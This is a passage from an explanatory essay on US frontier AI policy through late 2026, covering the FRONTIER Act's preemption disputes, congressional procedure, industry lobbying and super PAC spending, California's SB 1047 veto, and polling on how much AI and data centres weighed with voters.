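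Opponents reply that states have acted when Congress has not. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said that tying the hands of states was "not acceptable". The pacing problem strengthens their case because, if Congress is slow, a federal law that stops states from adding safety duties blocks the legislatures most likely to respond to the next danger.

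The three-year limit in the June draft was an attempt to meet this objection. The draft's block on state laws would lapse unless Congress renewed it, which made it easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had rejected. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that Trahan's involvement put her at odds with House Democratic leaders. According to Hendrix, the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". One of them, Rep. Ted Lieu, had led the bipartisan House task force on AI with Obernolte. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry groups as well.

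The July bill preempts state law on fewer subjects than the June draft but has no end date, which helps groups worried about broad preemption and hurts those worried about permanent preemption. Saxena's September article still described a three-year limit, which belongs to the June draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) took a middle position. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place if a court struck down the disclosure rules, because the bill does not tie preemption to the new federal duties.

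According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

That change to preemption would satisfy many critics but remove most of what the other side wanted. Blocking state laws weaker than the federal standard does little for developers, because those laws add little to their burden. Stricter state laws would survive, and companies would still have to follow each of them. Obernolte's hesitation is understandable even if he supports every safety duty in the bill.

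Other lawmakers want different laws. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. In March, Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that combined AI rules with child safety measures and audits for political bias, according to Mondaq. In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. These proposals would regulate different things and put different agencies in charge, and removing a few committee stages would not make their sponsors agree.

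By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Neither chamber had passed it by 4 December. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it and send it back to committee.

### Who gets to handle AI

One remedy for scattered jurisdiction would be a single AI committee with its own members and expert staff. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a select panel in the House. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood.

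The chairs have a reasonable argument for keeping jurisdiction, since AI affects banking, medicine, defence and education, and the committees for those subjects know how existing law works. But a chair who gives up jurisdiction also loses hearings, staff and influence over the industry. A select panel might not solve the problem, because the House can create one that investigates but cannot send bills to the floor.

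A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also launched in November with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems fail. A caucus can spread knowledge among members, but it has no formal power to advance a bill.

### Congress can move quickly

Congress has overcome the same obstacles when enough members agreed on what to do. On 5 March 2024 House members introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which now holds the FRONTIER Act, approved it 50 to 0 two days later. The House passed it 352 to 65 on 13 March. The bill stalled in the Senate until House leaders attached a revised version to a foreign aid package. President Biden signed the package on 24 April, seven weeks after the bill appeared.

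The Take It Down Act is a closer comparison because it deals partly with AI. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, makes doing so a crime, and requires websites to remove them. A first version passed the Senate in December 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended. Sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

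Both laws had a narrower purpose than the FRONTIER Act and needed no new corps of licensed auditors. Lawmakers had also debated TikTok for years before March 2024, so much of the work came before the seven weeks counted here. But the cases show that a bill can get through committee and the floor quickly when leaders want a result and members have agreed on the remedy.

Congress also chose how to use its time in 2026. In mid-September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson wanted a solution first, but the FRONTIER Act had already waited nearly two months, and Obernolte expected no hearing until November. On a related subject, senators introduced a bill on energy permits and data centre costs in September, and on 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance it.

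Procedure therefore helps explain why a serious bill introduced in late July was not law by early December. It explains less about the three years between Altman's testimony and the June draft, when the House had no comparable bill to process. Members may have held off writing one because they expected it to fail, but that is hard to separate from disagreement or lack of interest. Britain has far fewer veto points and has also been slow, so delay does not require many of them.

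### Divided government from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, while Trump remains president. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Their new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law and wants national standards with independent verification. A Speaker sympathetic to regulation could give the FRONTIER Act the hearing and vote that Johnson did not give it.

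A bill will still have to pass the Senate and could be vetoed. Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes if their own members stay united. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. On the present count, that would require at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Executive Order 14365 had made preemption one of Trump's goals.

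This makes the choice over preemption harder. Trahan's new version may be easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it offers less to the Republicans whose votes it would need in the Senate and to the president, who would have to sign it. A bill that blocks stricter state laws might win over some of them, but it could also lose Democrats who objected to preemption in 2026.

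## The case that the industry has blocked or shaped the rules

Critics of the AI companies believe the industry has used its money and its access to officials to prevent a binding federal law. Some also expect the companies to shape any law that does pass. Both suspicions concern regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

### Why a few firms can outweigh a large public

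The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one. When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A member will pay for a campaign alone only if their share of the gain exceeds the whole cost, and shares tend to be larger in small groups.

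Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each but save 250 million adults a total of $2 billion by preventing accidents. The public would gain twice what the companies would lose. But any one company could spend $10 million to defeat the rule and still be $190 million better off, while each adult stands to gain only $8 and has little reason to write to Congress. Higher stakes would not solve this problem, because one letter would still have little effect on the outcome. Olson thought large groups could organise by offering members benefits that outsiders could not get, such as the insurance and journals that professional associations provide.

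The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or barriers that keep out new competitors, and it offers politicians votes and campaign money in return. Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976 with a model in which politicians weigh the industry's support against the anger of everyone else, so an industry seldom gets all it wants.

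Olson's argument explains how companies could block a law. Stigler's argument suggests that the largest developers might welcome one if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. A licence of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 could have that effect, although he wanted to exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers, which we would not expect, on Stigler's argument, of a law the industry had obtained for its own benefit.

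*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, doubts that technology companies want such barriers. It says these companies have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades, although large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies whose business AI threatens to put pressure on a regulator, which could therefore end up serving an industry other than the one it regulates.

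### Channels of influence

Companies can spend money on lobbyists and elections. They can also steer which questions officials take up, control the technical information officials rely on, and exchange staff with government.

In an early study of industry influence on AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on certain goals. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven mentioned officials deferring to people of high status. The movement of staff was not among the most common answers. Because the study records what informed people suspected in 2024, it cannot be used to establish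 how often any of these channels changed a decision.

For a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the industry's methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The study has the same limit as the earlier work, because news reports can show that companies used a method, but much less often whether it worked.

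Agenda-setting is hard to observe because it can keep a proposal from reaching a vote. Analysts told a panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that by May 2026 large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a federal standard that would preempt state laws. If lawmakers start from that request, they spend much of their time deciding which state laws to block and less time deciding what to require of developers.

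Executives also have direct access to the White House. Zuckerberg, Huang, the investor Marc Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison sit on its AI advisory council, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Zuckerberg was reportedly among those who spoke to the president before Trump called off the May order, and he reportedly started the September accord.

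Companies gain influence by controlling information, even when they pressure no one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources and the industry knows far more than its regulator. Officials who know they don't understand the technology turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. This is a good reason to build expertise inside government, but not to suspect every meeting with a company, because legislators who consulted no developers would probably write bad rules for frontier models.

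Academic advice on AI policy is not fully independent of the industry. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The paper also found that a well-known call for "evidence-based" AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

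Staff move between the AI industry and government. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI, and Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, to run the White House science office. Sacks kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies while advising Trump, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. But Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for worrying about catastrophic risk, joined the government's AI Safety Institute under Biden. We can't infer which policy a person will favour from their career in industry, although a continuing investment gives them a financial reason to prefer one.

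### Spending on lobbyists

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. The table combines figures from these filings as reported by Issue One, Fortune (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

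| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | Less than Meta |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Lobbying spending is growing fastest among the newer companies. POGO, a watchdog group, calculates in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It puts their combined total for the quarter at about $7.5 million, while Infobae's figures from the filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. This also means comparisons between Nvidia and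 the two labs are only approximate. Infobae gives Nvidia's 2025 total as $6 million, a million more than Issue One does.

The broader industry spends much more. Clients paid Washington lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

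These sums are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules because companies report their spending on many subjects together. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* lists copyright, cybersecurity tests and safety oversight among OpenAI's subjects, and 6G networks and export controls among Nvidia's. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Google lobbied on at least a dozen AI and child safety bills in late 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the lobbying had been as much about winning supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation. Companies also don't have to disclose in their filings whether they wanted a bill to pass or fail.

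### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in 2026. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state regulation. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its nonprofit can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, as HR NEWS (2026) explains in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Meta set up two super PACs of its own and pledged tens of millions of dollars to candidates in state races through one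 of them, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Two former members of Congress founded it: Brad Carson, a Democrat who also leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

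Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The article notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Its higher success rate is therefore hard to attribute to its spending. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

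The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's frontier safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June, so spending alone cannot explain the result. Still, the campaign showed other politicians that a state legislator who wrote AI rules could attract millions of dollars in opposition.

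Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina in November although Leading the Future and a closely linked group had spent $4.8 million on her.

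Not all of the advertisements were about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2025) describes an early one that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a Trump conservative and mentioned "American technology investment" but not AI. The network seems to have been more interested in electing friendly members of Congress than in changing voters' minds about regulation. That approach works best when voters pay little attention to an issue.

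### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill that several of the largest AI companies opposed, and the governor vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February of that year. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to:

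- write a safety plan before training a model, publish a version of it and follow it;
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

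The bill also protected whistleblowers. If a violation led to serious harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The FRONTIER Act now has the same threshold for computing operations, the same 72-hour deadline and a yearly audit.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In a letter to Wiener in August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Other critics feared that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with their open models, which anyone can download and alter.

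Some opposition came from outside the companies. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight California Democrats in the US House urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him. One of them, Scott Peters, is now a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so at least in his case the preference for federal rules was not just an excuse to avoid regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would harm academic research, though she had also co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up that Andreessen Horowitz funded.

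Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, and so did Musk, although he owns an AI company. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign.

Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and in August he accepted several of its requests. The amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced criminal penalties for false statements to the state with civil ones. They lowered the required standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care". They also stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely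 outweigh its costs".

A developer had openly helped to weaken enforcement of a law that would apply to it. People disagree about whether the changes also made the law worse. Removing the agency left fewer officials who could update the rules, but "reasonable care" is a legal standard that courts know how to apply. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose the law even after these concessions.

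Despite the companies' opposition, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

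His message gives some support to each side of the argument about capture. He rejected OpenAI's main point, writing that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. But he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had publicly worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. After the veto he asked Li and other academics to advise him on AI safeguards. In 2025 he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also covers only models above a computing threshold. This suggests that he objected to more than the size test and cared at least as much about how heavy the duties were.

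A governor may think that heavy legal duties would hurt his state's economy even if no company has persuaded him of it. Officials depend on companies for jobs and tax revenue, so they may protect an industry that hasn't asked for protection. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, and it differs from the pressure from organised interests that Olson and Stigler describe. The veto is consistent with both explanations, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

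### What would separate influence from agreement

Large spending does not prove influence. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) why companies give so little if they can buy policies worth billions. Most of the estimates they collected showed no clear effect of campaign contributions on how legislators voted. However, those studies looked mostly at votes, and an industry that opposes a bill would rather stop it before it reaches a vote.

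The timing also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI had no federal lobbyists until November 2023 and had spent only about $2 million on lobbying by the end of 2024, yet Congress had passed no rules for frontier AI by then. Meta and Google spent far more in those years, but much of it went to lobbying on other subjects.

The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws is stronger evidence that the industry does not simply control the rules, because the vote preserved the laws that Leading the Future's backers and Meta most wanted to stop. The industry also did not prevent the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

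Developers do not agree with one another. Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded opposite sides of the same elections. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, although Brockman had helped fund the network that resists strict ones. Congress has not passed such rules, so one of the largest developers evidently cannot get a law just by asking for it.

This disagreement weakens the claim that the industry wrote the policy, but not the claim that parts of the industry blocked a law. Because a bill can be stopped at many points in Congress, a few wealthy companies and investors could help block one even if most developers wanted it to pass.

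It is hard to tell whether industry influence produced Trump's light-touch policy, because he and many executives say they want the same thing. Cases in which an official's stated aims conflict with a company's interests are more informative. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Huang, according to Lau and colleagues. That decision is surprising from an administration whose main argument against regulation is the race with China. It is not conclusive evidence of influence, since supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But it is better evidence than a speech against regulation, which Trump might have given without any lobbying.

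Private records could help in other cases. Investigators could compare a company's draft with the final text of an order, or check whether an official changed position soon after a meeting and whether he had learned new facts there. The calls before Trump dropped the May order are an obvious place to look. If the executives told him something important that his own advisers had missed, that may explain his decision. If they offered no new argument, political pressure is the more likely explanation. From January, Democrats will have the power to subpoena such records, although the White House may resist.

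Researchers will also be able to study votes in the new Congress. To compare members backed by Leading the Future with those backed by Public First, they would have to start with what each member said about AI before the networks backed them, because both networks chose many candidates who already agreed with them. Some of those candidates have already disappointed their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

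## The case that voters did not make politicians act

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but few seem to have chosen a candidate for that reason. Members of Congress could therefore fail to act without much risk of losing votes. This explanation fits the delay under Biden better than deliberate restraint does, because it requires only that Congress had more pressing things to do, not that anyone in power opposed a law.

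### Why a majority can want a law and not get it

Issue salience is how much an issue affects voters' choice of candidate, as distinct from what they think about the issue. A voter has one vote for each office, so that vote has to cover everything a candidate stands for. Someone who wants strict AI rules may still vote for an opponent of those rules whose views on taxes or abortion they share.

Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 68,000 want more regulation of AI and 8,000 want less. If 1% of the larger group would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who promises a law gains at most 680 votes. If 15% of the smaller group would do so, perhaps because they work in the industry, the candidate loses up to 1,200. The promise could therefore lose the candidate votes overall, even though supporters of more regulation outnumber opponents by more than eight to one.

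*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. A state's law matched what most of its people wanted only about half the time. Salience was one of the factors that most affected how well the two matched.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why companies tend to win on issues that voters ignore. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and the rules in each country ended up close to what organised managers wanted. Managers could lobby, and lawmakers also deferred to their expertise and gave them seats on the working groups that drafted the rules. Culpepper contrasted this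 with executive pay, which made voters angry. Expertise and access helped managers much less on that issue, because a politician who deferred to them could lose votes at the next election.

Frontier AI does not fit the theory perfectly. Culpepper judged salience largely by newspaper coverage, and newspapers have covered AI heavily since 2023. AI has therefore not been a quiet issue by his measure, although it may have had little effect on votes. But lawmakers depend on the companies for technical knowledge, much as he found in the takeover cases.

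Politicians sometimes heed quiet majorities. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress also worry about opinions voters might act on later, if an opponent drew attention to an unpopular vote. An opponent can easily use a recorded vote in an advertisement, but can do much less with a bill that waits in committee. This may partly explain why senators voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws but did not hurry to pass a federal law.

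### What Americans told pollsters

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March, 65% of 1,330 people answered "too little", including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Only 8% answered "too much". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 people answered "too little" between 16 June and 19 July, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Even among people in the first survey who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

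Polls taken after the summer's hacking incidents found similar discontent. In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 57% of voters thought the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. As the midterms approached, a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

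Voters had no obvious way to turn this discontent into a vote for regulation, because neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party on the subject and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at it. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas, people were more likely to answer "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, saw an opportunity for whichever party could convince the public that it had the right approach.

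Polls can also overstate the demand for a law. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) gives a well-known example in which most people in one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while most people in another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. A pollster who asks whether people support safety tests for AI without mentioning any objection is likely to overestimate support.

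The main results from Annenberg and AP-NORC avoid most of this problem because the pollsters asked people to choose between opposite answers, not whether they agreed with a statement. The AP-NORC result on human control is weaker evidence because people could call as many aims "very important" as they liked. About as many people gave that answer for protecting workers, and most gave it for economic growth.

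People will also give opinions on laws they know nothing about. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third took a position on it. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1% of people were unsure whether the government had done enough about AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Many people seem to know which way they want policy to move without having a particular law in mind. A politician may be able to satisfy such a general demand with a speech or a voluntary accord.

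Approving of a rule is also easier than accepting its drawbacks. In 2018 AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 57% of Americans would support a $1 monthly charge on their electricity bills to fight climate change, but 68% would oppose a $10 charge. Annenberg mentioned no drawbacks in its question about AI. Stricter rules for frontier models might delay useful products or, if Trump is right, lower share prices and weaken the American lead over China.

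The AP-NORC answers suggest that people would tolerate some of this. Only about half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to make the trade-offs that a law would involve.

### How much AI weighed with voters

Estimates of how important AI is to voters depend heavily on the question. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and its results have no category for AI, only one for the "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff to choose the three issues they expected to matter most to voters (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). AP-NORC asked registered voters what the next Congress should give the highest priority (reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress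 to focus on costs and Iran*). Pew Research Center asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

| Question in 2026 | Share choosing AI | Highest-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country (Gallup, July) | Less than 0.5% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Three most important issues to voters, as staff saw it (Punchbowl News, April) | 6%, with data centres | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |
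| Among the highest priorities for Congress (AP-NORC, October) | About 40%, for new AI laws | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% |
| Very important to the midterm vote (Pew Research Center, October) | 44% | The economy, 84% |

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows its technology category at no more than 1% from January through September. This probably understates concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment". Gallup also recorded 1% or less for abortion every month from January to July, although abortion clearly moves some votes. In Pew's survey, AI ranked 11th, close behind abortion at 46% and gun policy at 45%. However, campaigners on abortion and guns have spent decades teaching politicians to fear voters who care about those issues.

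The staff survey is the most useful for explaining inaction because members of Congress respond to what they believe voters care about. In April 2026, only 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff put AI and data centres among the top three issues. A member who relied on staff advice had little electoral reason to spend time on a frontier safety bill.

AI had figured even less in earlier campaigns. Pew did not include it in its lists of voting issues for 2022 or 2024. The first clear sign of change came in November 2025 and concerned electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes power costs as a key issue in that month's elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, where plans for data centres had divided communities, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities.

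Opposition to data centres then grew quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people against new ones in their area rose from 49% in late winter to 61% in early summer. Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, Annenberg could confirm that individuals had changed their minds. But the same people had not become more pessimistic about AI itself. The share who expected it to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, too small a change to mean much. This suggests that, at least until July, AI was becoming an election issue mainly because of data centres.

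Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that by May, 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Pew later found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while only 8% liked them. Politicians noticed this opposition, and Desjardins and Anderson reported in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that candidates were racing to shape data centre policy.

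### The midterms of November 2026

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and gained six governorships, giving them 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring cite the combined 56% as evidence that AI played a central part in the elections. Lau and colleagues concluded that voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

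That conclusion relies heavily on one question, which sources describe differently. Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues describe it as being about AI and data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If the question joined the two issues, someone worried about noise from a new data centre and someone worried about losing control of AI would have given the same answer. If it was only about data centres, it did not measure concern about frontier models.

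Voters could also name several major factors. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News' overview of the exit polls (2026). When voters had to pick one most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found that more than half of voters considered corruption crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). That is more than twice the share who said so of data centres in NBC's poll. Inflation and dislike of Trump would probably have hurt Republicans badly even if there had been no data centres.

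The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because they were decisions with legal consequences. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 successful measures to restrict data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports that 40 of 41 passed. Ohio voters banned the construction of data centres, Maine voters approved a 180-day moratorium, and Kansas voters prohibited a type of battery storage. These measures restrict what companies can build, but they do not require a developer to test a model or report an accident.

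Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods, as well as rising energy prices. His view has some support from CBS, which found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres in their community.

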